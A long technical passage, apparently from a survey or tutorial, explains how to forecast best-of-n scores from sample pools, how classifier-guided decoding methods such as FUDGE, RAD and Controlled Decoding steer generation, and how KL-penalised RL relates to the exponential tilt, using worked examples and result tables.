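One draws N outputs for each prompt, using the same temperature and other settings that best-of-n will use, and scores them all. The subset-averaging estimator from *WebGPT* then gives each prompt's expected score at every n up to N, without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Averaging over prompts gives the curve of expected score against n, and resampling the prompts gives error bars.

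With many prompts, N doesn't have to be much larger than the biggest n of interest, because the errors on different prompts are independent and tend to cancel. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 64 scores varies by about 0.45 standard deviations from pool to pool. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces this sampling error to about 0.02. That takes 32,000 generations, and the same samples give the forecast for every smaller n.

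Amini and colleagues tested how many samples it takes to estimate each prompt's score distribution, which their rank-based training objective requires. They ran the test on sentiment control, the most common use of these methods. They took 5,000 prompts from the openings of IMDB film reviews, scored the base model's continuations with a sentiment classifier, and compared the distribution estimated from M samples with the one estimated from 600.

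| Samples per prompt (M) | Prompts where the two distributions differed significantly |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.14% |
| 20 | 4.02% |
| 100 | 1.14% |
| 200 | 0.06% |
| 250 | 0% |

At 200 samples, only three of 5,000 prompts still differed, and at 250 none did. On one prompt with a negative opening, where the scores clustered at the low end, the estimate had stopped changing by 100 samples. Amini and colleagues also found that models trained to imitate best-of-10 remained competitive with just 32 samples per prompt, which took about ten minutes to generate.

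A set of 250 samples may be too small for large n. The comparison used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 250 samples against 600, a gap of up to about ten percentage points passes at the usual 5% threshold. The test could therefore miss an error in the top 1% of scores, which determine the results for best-of-100 and beyond. The rejection rates are also suspiciously low, since two independent samples from the same distribution should fail the test about 5% of the time by chance. The smaller sets may have been part of the 600, which would make some of the agreement automatic.

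This weakness probably doesn't matter much for this metric, because a probability can't exceed 1. Once best-of-50 averages 0.99 on a prompt, a mistake about the tail can shift the forecast for larger n by at most 0.01. A forecast of log odds from the same pool would be much less reliable, because log odds have no upper limit.

### Beyond the size of the pool

A pool of N samples contains very little information about the best-of-n score when n is far above N. If scores don't tie, the best of n fresh samples outscores everything in the pool with probability n/(n + N), since each of the n + N samples is equally likely to be the highest. This probability is 50% at n = N and 91% at n = 10N, so a forecast for best-of-10,000 from a pool of 1,000 is mostly about texts that score higher than any yet seen.

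Forecasts for more attempts than the pool has samples can be badly wrong, especially with pass/fail scores. If none of 1,000 programs passes, the true pass rate could be zero, or it could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Best-of-10,000 would never succeed in the first case and would practically always succeed in the second. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard estimator is undefined when the number of attempts exceeds the pool size. Drawing from the pool with replacement does give an estimate, but it only approaches the highest score already in the pool.

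Forecasting the gain for a larger n requires an assumption about the tail of the score distribution. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) assumes that the tail is normal, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The method takes the top 10% of the pool, finds the normal distribution whose tail has the same mean and variance, and uses it to calculate the expected maximum for the larger n. If the assumption holds, the error has an upper bound that grows only like √(ln n / N), so a hundredfold increase in n reduces accuracy only slightly.

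They tested the assumption on 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. A normal curve fitted to all the scores had R² values of 0.985 and 0.971, and one fitted to only the top 20% had values of 0.996 and 0.999. Nine more examples looked similar. These results are good evidence about the tail within a pool of 5,000, but they can't establish whether the fit holds for more extreme scores.

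The evidence that the forecasts are useful is more indirect. Li and colleagues used them to decide which partial solution should get more samples, and this search beat best-of-n at the same budget. On one set of 30 problems with a small model, its total reward at n = 1,000 was 120.2, against 92.9 for best-of-n. Choosing by forecast also did better than choosing by average score (91.2 against 61.5 at n = 500). But at n = 1,000 each forecast was based on 65 samples, with only about six in the tail. Individual forecasts from so few samples must be noisy, and the search only needed them to rank eight candidates reasonably well.

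One can easily construct a case where a normal fit fails. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the scores for a prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions, and notes that the one with the larger variance usually determines the maximum. Suppose that 95% of texts come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the other 5% from one with the same mean and standard deviation 2. A single normal curve fitted to all the scores puts the threshold for the top 0.1% at 3.3, but the true value is 4.1. Most texts in the top 1% come from the minority component, and a pool of 100 has about one sample in that range.

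Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the errors of a tail fit over a much longer range. They gave each query a probability of eliciting a harmful answer and forecast the highest probability among n queries, which, like the best-of-n score, is the largest of n draws. They transformed the probabilities to a scale where theory predicts a straight line, fitted a line to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 queries, and extrapolated to between 10,000 and 90,000 queries.

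The tail fit's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A log-normal curve fitted to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Tiny probabilities are hard to forecast, and errors in an average sentiment score would look much smaller, but relying on ten extreme values is risky for any metric.

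Forecasting a pass/fail score requires estimating how many prompts are nearly impossible. A common shortcut is to plot the log of the pass rate against the log of the number of attempts and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicted pass rates above 100%. One reason is that the points aren't independent, because on any prompt with both passes and failures, the estimate for one number of attempts determines the estimate for every other. Another is that the early part of a curve can follow a different power law from the later part.

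They instead fit a beta distribution to the pass rates across prompts, using the raw counts of passes and attempts. On coding, mathematics and jailbreaking problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each, this method's forecasts were the most accurate. In a simulation with 64 problems and only four attempts at each, its typical error at 1,000 attempts was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for an earlier way of fitting the beta distribution. The simulation was favourable because it drew the pass rates uniformly from 0 to 1, which is a beta distribution. When half the problems are impossible, a few attempts at each can't distinguish them from hard ones, and the forecast is too high.

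### Why a simple curve for the proxy score failed

One well-known result seems to contradict this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports no satisfactory formula for how proxy scores rise with KL divergence. A straight line in √KL fitted poorly, though it looked about right on the plots, and formulas fitted at low divergence consistently underestimated proxy scores at high divergence. Surprisingly, gold scores were easier to model, and a two-parameter curve described them well.

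But the failure to find a simple formula doesn't mean that best-of-n's proxy score is unpredictable. The paper's best-of-n curves came from pools of base-model samples, and those samples were already enough to compute the proxy score for every n that the pool covered. A formula in √KL has to replace the entire score distribution with one or two numbers, and the integral at the start of this section gives no reason to expect that to work.

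Even for normally distributed scores, the gain isn't exactly proportional to √KL. The gain divided by √KL rises from 1.29 at n = 4 to 1.35 at n = 60,000, so a line from the origin through the gain at n = 1,000 is about 1% too low at n = 60,000. For the log-odds scores from the earlier table, which have slightly heavier tails, a line drawn the same way is 16% too low. The paper's errors are in the same direction, so heavier-than-normal tails are one plausible explanation. Averaging over prompts with different tails could have a similar effect.

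The average target under best-of-n is given by the same integral, with q(u) replaced by g(u), the average target among base-model texts whose proxy score has rank u. The base model and the two scorers also determine this average in advance. Estimating g near the top requires measuring the target on the highest-scoring texts, which is expensive if the target is human judgement. Unlike q, g can fall as u rises.

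## How a classifier steers generation token by token

Before each token is chosen, classifier-guided decoding raises the probability of candidate tokens that a classifier predicts will lead to the desired attribute. This produces a steered text in one pass without discarding any samples, whereas best-of-n can only choose among texts that the base model has already finished.

### From Bayes' rule to a next-token formula

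Let a be the wanted attribute, such as "this review is positive", and let x with subscript <t be the text before position t. The base model supplies the probability of each candidate for the next token. We want the probability of that token given that the finished text will have the attribute, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{p(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

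The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can drop it and rescale the results to sum to 1. Yang and Klein built FUDGE on this rule. An exponent λ, the guidance strength, makes the classifier count for more or less:

$$p_\lambda(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)^{\lambda}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The film was" and there are three candidates.

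| Next token | Base probability (λ = 0) | Chance that the finished review is positive | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 60% | 40% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| good | 30% | 70% | 38.5% | 37.6% |
| superb | 10% | 95% | 17.4% | 57.8% |

For "superb" at λ = 5, the product is 0.10 × 0.95⁵ = 0.077. The three products sum to 0.134, so the probability of "superb" is 0.077/0.134, or about 58%.

If the classifier is exact and every finished review is either positive or not, decoding with λ = 1 samples from the base model's distribution restricted to positive reviews, in their original proportions. This happens because multiplying the Bayes factors along the whole text cancels all the intermediate terms. In the example, 54.5% of the base model's reviews would end up positive, so the KL divergence from the base model is −ln 0.545, or 0.61 nats.

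Raising λ to 5 can't improve on that, because every review is already positive, but it still changes the text. "Superb" now opens 58% of reviews instead of 17%, and the divergence is at least 1.19 nats. The formula avoids "long" as a risky start, although later steering could have made the review positive ("long, but I never wanted it to end"). Yang and Klein note that strengthening the classifier this way is easy but departs from Bayes' rule, and they don't use it. With a real classifier, which is often unsure about short openings, a larger λ can still raise the score.

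### What the main designs compute at each step

*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), the earliest of the well-known designs, attaches a small classifier to the base model's hidden layers and uses it to change the model's internal state. For each token, PPLM calculates which change to the stored record of earlier tokens would most increase the classifier's score. It nudges the record in that direction, usually three to ten times, and then recomputes the next-token probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked updates soon produce text that merely fools the classifier, so PPLM penalises KL divergence during the updates and blends the steered probabilities with the original ones. It can also generate several steered texts and keep the best, combining guidance with best-of-n sampling.

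*GeDi* (2020) gets its class probabilities from a language model conditioned on a code for the wanted or unwanted class. For each candidate token, it adds the token to the text and compares how probable the result is under each code. If the text is three times as probable under "positive" and the classes are equally common, the probability of "positive" is 75%. A language model outputs probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once, so GeDi can score every candidate without a separate run for each. The ratios multiply across tokens, so twenty tokens that are each 1.2 times as likely under "positive" give odds of 38 to 1. This may be why GeDi divides its log probabilities by the length of the text.

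*DExperts* (2021) uses two fine-tuned language models, an expert trained on text with the attribute and an anti-expert trained on text without it. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to a chosen power. With ideal experts, that ratio is the factor by which a token changes the odds of the attribute. Odds grow much faster than probabilities near certainty, so in the film example a power of 1 would give "superb" a probability of 63%, more than the Bayes formula gives it at λ = 5.

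Because FUDGE's classifier predicts the label of the finished text, the method can choose words that set up a later one. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, it could have written "clear" after the seventh, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth. PPLM completed none of the 154 couplets correctly. Yang and Klein suspect that the base model's last hidden layer doesn't hold information about metre and rhyme in an accessible form.

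*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) replaces the classifier with a small reward model that gives each candidate token a score ρ between 0 and 1. RAD keeps the k most likely tokens, multiplies each probability by exp(λρ), where λ is the steering strength (β in the paper), and rescales. The reward model reads only from left to right, so it can reuse its computation on the earlier text and process just the new token for each candidate.

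*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) uses a value function, V, to estimate the average final score if the base model finishes the text from a given point. The method multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV). The paper also proposes a blockwise version, which samples K continuations of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. This is the same as best-of-n when a block is as long as the whole text.

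Deng and Raffel estimated the computation per token relative to ordinary decoding, using k = 20 for RAD.

| Method | Base model GPT-2 Large | Base model LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| RAD | 3.4× | 1.03× |

A small external scorer uses almost no compute compared with a large base model, whereas PPLM has to run the large model several times. The estimate for PPLM is too low in practice because it counts only one update per token. *DExperts* reports that PPLM took about 100 times as long as either GeDi or DExperts.

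### What has changed in 2025 and 2026

The August 2026 survey *Beyond Tokens* still presents PPLM and RAD as examples of classifier-guided decoding. Newer work keeps the basic idea but changes the scorer or the kind of generator.

RAD needs k scorings per token, one for each candidate. To reduce this computation, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, trained a version that scores all candidates in one run by combining a summary of the text so far with a stored vector for each token. When trained from the original RAD scorer, this version matched it on toxicity and did slightly better on sentiment, but it did slightly worse when trained directly on labelled reviews. The design limits how strongly a token's effect can depend on its context. A rule that allows some combinations of first name and surname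 and blocks others could exceed that limit, but sentiment apparently doesn't.

*Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) also applies the Bayes formula, including the strength λ, to a model that generates chemical reactants as sequences of tokens. Gradient guidance is used again in diffusion language models, which fill in tokens over several passes. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) computes the reward gradient once per pass and reuses it for several tokens, which makes guided generation up to 4.4 times faster than guiding one token at a time.

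### Scoring a text that isn't finished

All of these methods need a score for a fragment, while the metric applies to the finished text. For example, the words in the opening "The film was supposed to be" are neutral, but reviews that start this way often turn out negative, and a good fragment score has to reflect that.

An ordinary classifier may not score unfinished text reliably. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model trained only to rank finished texts can give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones, because nothing in its training constrains them. In the extreme case, it scores every fragment 0 and gives a correct score only at the final token. Guided decoding would then choose tokens exactly as the base model does until the last step. They propose training on fragments too, treating each fragment of a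 preferred text as better than the matching fragment of a rejected one.

A scorer's estimates also depend on who wrote the endings in its training data. One trained on fragments of customer reviews estimates how customers tend to finish them, which can differ from how the base model would. Mudgal and colleagues show that FUDGE-style training converges to the right value function, under regularity conditions, if the training texts come from the base model. Their CD-Q method can also learn from other texts. It sets a fragment's value to the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the real score only when the text is complete.

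*Merge and Guide* (2025) steers with a value model because reward models trained on complete responses were less accurate on partial ones. Process reward models, which grade intermediate steps, are another option, but they work best in mathematics and code, where the steps are clearly defined.

Another solution is to estimate the final text and score that estimate. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) describes a generator that refines a whole text from noise and can jump from any intermediate state to an estimate of the final text. Its reward model can therefore train on clean, finished text. The paper compares this generator with diffusion models on tasks that include steering toward IMDB sentiment, and the diffusion models needed classifiers trained on corrupted text.

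### Why normalising at each step changes the result

The exponential tilt over whole texts multiplies each finished text's probability by exp(score/β), then rescales once over all texts. Guided decoding rescales at every token, over only the possible next tokens, so even a perfect forecast of the average score doesn't make it match the tilt. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) calls the constant used to rescale over all texts global and the one used at each token local.

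Suppose the base model writes two-token reviews. Half the time it starts with "Utterly", followed equally often by "superb" (score 1) or "dreadful" (score 0). The other half of the time it writes "Quite decent" (score 0.5). If β is set so that exp(score/β) is 9, 1 and 3 for these three reviews, the tilt gives them weights of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. These sum to 4, so the probabilities are 56.25%, 6.25% and 37.5%, and 62.5% of reviews start with "Utterly".

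When the classifier steers one token at a time, both first tokens have an expected score of 0.5, so the first step leaves "Utterly" at 50%. The second step then makes "superb" nine times as likely as "dreadful". The final probabilities are 45% for "Utterly superb", 5% for "Utterly dreadful" and 50% for the other first token. Rescaling after "Utterly" discards the information that this branch contains the most heavily weighted review.

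The token probabilities depend on how fragments are scored. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a fragment by its best possible completion, which would be 1 for "Utterly" and 0.5 for "Quite". *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fragment score that reproduces the tilt is the average of exp(score/β) over the base model's completions. In the example, that average is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for "Utterly" and 3 for "Quite", which gives "Utterly" the correct probability of 5/(5 + 3) = 62.5%.

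| Fragment scored by | Share starting "Utterly" | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Best average possible at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 50% | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Best completion | 75% | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Average of exp(score/β) | 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.75 |

The losses are small here, but a real text has hundreds of steps. Mudgal and colleagues prove that exp(λV) is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against divergence at each token separately, which they note is more restrictive than the objective for whole texts. Rashid and colleagues find that, with their fragment-trained scorer, each next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two different optimal policies, one for fragments of the current length and one for fragments a token shorter. The distributions therefore don't come from a single policy for whole texts.

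Computing the exact fragment score usually takes too much computation, so a network approximates it, and small errors can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, where a text is acceptable if it has no c. A correct decoder would write a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every acceptable fragment ending in a by 10%, the decoder writes a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 tokens, the difference is hardly noticeable. Over 10,000 tokens, it produces about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, when chance variation is only about 50 either way, so the output is almost always atypical. In a second example, the scorer is right but one token late, so every candidate gets the same score and the scorer has no effect on which token is chosen.

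They propose letting the decoder erase tokens as well as add them, with probabilities chosen so that errors from a broad class of scorer mistakes don't grow with length. In tests on matching brackets and writing Python test cases, this method produced more accurate distributions than simpler sampling methods.

### Selection pressure without a ceiling

The divergence of a guided text is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts the guided decoder generates. A shift of 0.05 nats per token is hard to see in any one choice, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 10 nats. Best-of-n reaches that divergence only when n is about 60,000.

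Best-of-n can make any text at most n times more likely, but the strength λ sets no comparable limit. In RAD, one step can multiply a token's probability by up to exp(λ), so twenty steps at λ = 10 could in principle multiply a text's probability by exp(200). The actual divergence is much smaller, but it depends on the prompt, the scorer and the length of the text, so one has to measure it. This is easy for token-by-token methods, because the program has the original and steered distributions at every step and can add up the exact divergences during generation.

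Truncation also adds to the divergence. If the 20 most likely tokens hold 80% of the probability at each step, keeping only those adds 0.22 nats per token even at λ = 0, or about 4.5 nats over a 20-token sequence. A reported divergence therefore means little unless we know whether the base model was truncated in the same way.

Some of the best-of-n forecast still applies to guided decoding. Once the KL divergence is known, the σ√(2·KL) limit and the reward-KL frontier bound the score from above. In the ideal case of an exact classifier at λ = 1, one can forecast everything, including the target, from only the base-model samples that have the attribute.

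Guided decoding lacks best-of-n's formula for the KL divergence, and it can't simply reuse one pool of samples for every setting. One can reweight base-model samples by how much more likely the guided decoder would be to write them, but the number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the divergence. At 10 nats it is in the tens of thousands, and scoring every candidate token at every step of each sample takes about as much computation as guided generation. Guided decoding also depends on the values of the scores, not just their ranking as in best-of-n, so replacing a probability with log odds changes every guided step.

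### RAD's sentiment experiment

Deng and Raffel tested RAD by steering GPT-2 Large against the sentiment of its prompts. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Of these prompts, 2,500 were negative, 5,000 neutral and 2,500 positive. The reward model was a GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and then on SST-2, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews. They used a separate classifier, DistilBERT, to count the positive continuations and a larger GPT-2 to measure perplexity.

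The table shows results for steering toward positive text. Distinct bigrams measure variety by the number of different two-word sequences relative to length. PPO is a standard RL algorithm, and Quark is another fine-tuning method. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers.

| Method | Positive, negative prompts | Positive, neutral prompts | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
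| No steering | 0.0% | 50.0% | 11.4 | 0.85 |
| RAD, k = 20, λ = 10 | 20.0% | 86.2% | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| RAD, k = 20, λ = 30 | 43.9% | 94.8% | 16.7 | 0.77 |
| RAD, k = 20, λ = 60 | 53.2% | 96.6% | 25.1 | 0.73 |
| RAD, k = 50, λ = 30 | 52.3% | 95.4% | 25.0 | 0.81 |
| RAD, k = 50, λ = 60 | 63.6% | 97.0% | 39.2 | 0.78 |
| PPLM | 8.7% | 52.7% | 142.1 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 26.8% | 86.0% | 58.4 | 0.80 |
| DExperts | 36.4% | 94.5% | 25.8 | 0.84 |
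| PPO | 43.1% | 94.1% | 15.2 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 46.6% | 95.0% | 14.5 | 0.80 |

Light steering raises the positive rate substantially with little increase in perplexity, but stronger steering brings smaller gains and raises perplexity more. With k = 20 and λ = 10, the positive rate on neutral prompts rises by 36 points, while perplexity rises by only 1.5. Doubling λ from 30 to 60 raises the positive rate by less than two points on neutral prompts and by nine on negative ones, and increases perplexity by half.

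For the negative prompts, the base model produced practically no positive continuations, so best-of-25 would have had nothing positive to choose. Steering with RAD raised the positive rate to 64%. The base rate on neutral prompts is so close to 50% that the prompts were probably sorted using these same continuations. If so, fresh samples from the negative prompts would be positive slightly more often than 0.0%, but best-of-n would still need a very large n to find a positive one.

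RAD with k = 20 and λ = 30 roughly matches PPO's positive rates at slightly higher perplexity. This comparison is unfair to RAD because PPO and Quark used the DistilBERT evaluator in training, which makes their positive rates proxy scores. The evaluator was held out from RAD, but it isn't fully independent, since it and RAD's reward model were both trained on SST-2. RAD did less well at steering toward negative text. At its strongest setting, it left 28.8% of continuations of positive prompts positive, compared with 27.5% for Quark, and its perplexity was 40.1, compared with Quark's 14.7.

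Results like these depend a good deal on the evaluator and the setup. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) reran twelve systems (not including RAD) and judged sentiment with three classifiers. GeDi's output matched the requested sentiment 95.0% of the time according to DistilBERT, 97.6% according to a second classifier and 81.0% according to a third. On the neutral prompts, DExperts scored 50.5%, compared with 95.4% originally. Half the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so unsteered text would score about 50%. This suggests that the steering failed to take effect in the rerun, rather than that it works half as well as reported.

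### Controlled Decoding against best-of-n and RL

Perplexity doesn't measure how far a method has moved from the base model, so RAD's results can't go on a reward-KL plot. Mudgal and colleagues made such plots, with a small PaLM 2 model as the base. They compared their methods with best-of-n, PPO, and two methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers, DPO and IPO. They only included divergences below 10 nats because policies beyond that show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

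The first metric was the length of a reply in a Reddit conversation, where the proxy score and the target are the same. Blockwise decoding with CD-Q matched best-of-n in the tradeoff between length and divergence, and beat all the methods that train the model. With only six samples per block (K = 6), it reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Steering token by token did worse than the blockwise version but still beat DPO and IPO.

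When a larger PaLM 2 model judged helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token steering gave little improvement. Blockwise decoding helped substantially, but best-of-n did better. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise decoding beat IPO but again did worse than best-of-n. Steering probably did worse because the value functions predicted human preferences poorly. Helpfulness is much harder to predict from a fragment than length is, and even on finished answers the value functions matched human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that best-of-n used directly.

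Longer blocks gave a better win rate for the same divergence, which fits this explanation because each decision is then based on more text. The value functions also transferred to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, and performed about as well as best-of-n there.

For blockwise decoding, the horizontal positions on these plots are upper bounds. Each block adds at most ln K − (K − 1)/K nats, which is the best-of-n formula with n = K. At K = 6 that is 0.96 nats per block, so three blocks add at most about 2.9 nats, the same as best-of-50.

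This accumulation makes comparisons at equal K misleading. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that blockwise decoding with K = 4 achieved higher worst-case rewards than best-of-16 on 1,024 prompts. Blocks were 16 tokens long and replies up to 256, so a full-length reply involved 16 rounds of selection. By the same formula, the divergence could be as high as 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The blockwise method used less computation but may have applied much more selection pressure.

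## How reinforcement learning optimises the same score

When RL fine-tuning includes a KL penalty, the best possible result has a formula that depends only on the base model, the score and the size of the penalty, so in principle it is as predictable as best-of-n. Real training runs only approximate that result, some more closely than others.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Let Q be the base distribution, P the distribution of the model in training, and s the score. RL with a KL penalty maximises

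$$J(P) = \mathbb{E}_P[s] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the base model. At β = 0.1, one more nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues subtract β ln(P(x)/Q(x)) from the score of each sampled text x, so a text's reward falls as its probability under the trained model rises relative to the base model.

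The optimum is the exponential tilt,

$$P_\beta(x) = \frac{Q(x)\, e^{s(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x Q(x)\, e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short derivation. Taking logs and rearranging gives s(x) = β ln(P_β(x)/Q(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels Q and leaves

$$J(P) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\beta)$$

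Only the last term depends on P, and it is zero when P is the tilt and negative otherwise. The same identity gives the distance left in an unfinished run, which is the objective's shortfall from its maximum divided by β. If β = 0.1 and the shortfall is 0.05, the model is still 0.5 nats from the tilt.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the base model as a prior and exp(s/β) as the evidence. If the score is the log of a classifier's probability that a review is positive, and β = 1, the tilt multiplies each review's base probability by its chance of being positive. Guided decoding with an exact classifier does the same at λ = 1.

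The formula works only if Z is finite, which can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and texts are scored by log odds. At high scores, each extra unit of log odds makes a text about e times rarer, so reaching it adds about one nat of KL divergence. If β is below 1, the extra unit raises the score by more than it raises the penalty, so moving further always improves the objective. A real model's texts do have a highest log odds, so an optimum exists, but it could lie very close to that maximum.

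### When best-of-n gives the same distribution

On a pass/fail metric, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β) without changing the proportions among passing texts or among failing texts. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking also preserves those proportions. Both methods therefore produce distributions from the same family, and every n has a matching β.

If 20% of the base model's programs pass, the odds of passing are 0.25. Best-of-16 raises the pass rate to 97.2%, or odds of 34.5. The tilt has to multiply the odds by 138 to match this, so 1/β = ln 138 and β = 0.20.

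| n | Pass rate | β that gives the same distribution | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.0% | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 59.0% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 97.2% | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 0.064 | 1.61 |

The match holds for one prompt at a time. At a β of 0.20, a prompt with a base pass rate of 50% reaches 99.3%, about what best-of-7 would give. One with a base pass rate of 1% reaches 58%, which would take best-of-87; best-of-16 would give only 15%. So the same penalty results in much more selection pressure on hard prompts than on easy ones, at least if training reaches the optimum.

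With finely graded scores, the methods usually give different distributions. The tilt multiplies base probabilities by exp(s/β) and best-of-n multiplies them by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the rank. These agree only if

$$s = b + (n-1)\,\beta \ln u$$

for some constant b. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that this is the exact condition when no two samples tie. A sentiment classifier with evenly spread probabilities meets it if the score is the log probability, since then s = ln u. In that case best-of-n is the tilt with β = 1/(n − 1), and best-of-16 corresponds to β = 1/15.

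Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved a looser equivalence for long texts. They fix a divergence budget of δ nats per token, let the length m grow, and set n = exp(mδ). The KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by m, then tends to zero. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently of the earlier ones and that the score is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* lets each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones, but still requires a score that adds up over local pieces, which excludes a classifier that recognises sarcasm from the whole review.

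The theorem is also weaker than "equivalence" suggests. The total divergence can grow with the square root of the length and still satisfy it, because the divergence per token still goes to zero. n also has to grow exponentially with length, reaching about 22,000 for 200 tokens at 0.05 nats per token.

Yang and colleagues' numerical check is better evidence for moderate n. They drew random base distributions and scores over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and compared best-of-n with the tilt at the same divergence from the base model. The two were within 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the gap was sometimes larger but stayed below 0.5 nats.

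Base-model samples can also be used to approximate the tilt directly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version of best-of-n that picks one of the n samples at random, with weights that rise exponentially with the score, and proves bounds on its distance from the tilt at finite n. Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 samples per prompt to approximate ideal RL. A pool of that size can represent a divergence of at most ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which it reaches when all the weight falls on one sample. Within that range, an ideal RL run is about as easy to forecast as best-of-n. Ziegler and colleagues' training runs reached higher scores at divergences where this kind of estimate was no longer practical.

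### What a training run adds

Training works in rounds. After each update, the changed model writes the next batch of texts. Each update relies on a limited sample, so its direction is noisy. Training stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the model has reached the tilt.

Because the model generates its own training data, small changes compound. Suppose the base model follows one superlative with another 10% of the time. Ten repeats in a row then occur once in ten billion attempts, and best-of-1,000 can raise this to at most one in ten million. RL can make such long runs common without sampling one first, because runs of two or three already occur and score well, so training raises the chance of repeating. Once that chance is 50%, ten repeats occur about once in 1,000 attempts, and at 90% they occur in more than a third.

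Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from before RL and 16 from after, and grouped them by solution strategy. After RL, 12.7% of answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base answers to the same question. In one coding problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search.

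Sixteen samples are too few to show that a strategy was rare, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Tests with 1,024 attempts per problem give firmer evidence. On BoxNet, a task that wasn't part of the training, the model solved 34% of problems within 1,024 attempts before RL and 51% after. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, RL improved the model's results on a single attempt, but the model solved fewer problems within 1,024. RL had made some rare solutions common and apparently lost others. The average number of strategies per question also fell, from 3.24 to 2.66.

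These results depend on another difference between the two methods. Best-of-n selects separately for each prompt, while RL changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one prompt affects the output on others. Cheng and colleagues derive a formula for this effect in a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then writes an answer. In the formula, the change in a strategy's probability on a training prompt carries over to a new prompt, raised to a power that measures how similar the two prompts are.

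For example, suppose a model has two strategies, and training raises the probability of one from 10% to 80% on a prompt. On a new prompt with the same starting probabilities and a similarity of 0.5, the formula multiplies the favoured strategy's weight by √8 and the other's by √(2/9). After rescaling, the favoured strategy has a probability of 40%. The increase helps if that strategy also suits the new prompt and hurts if it doesn't.

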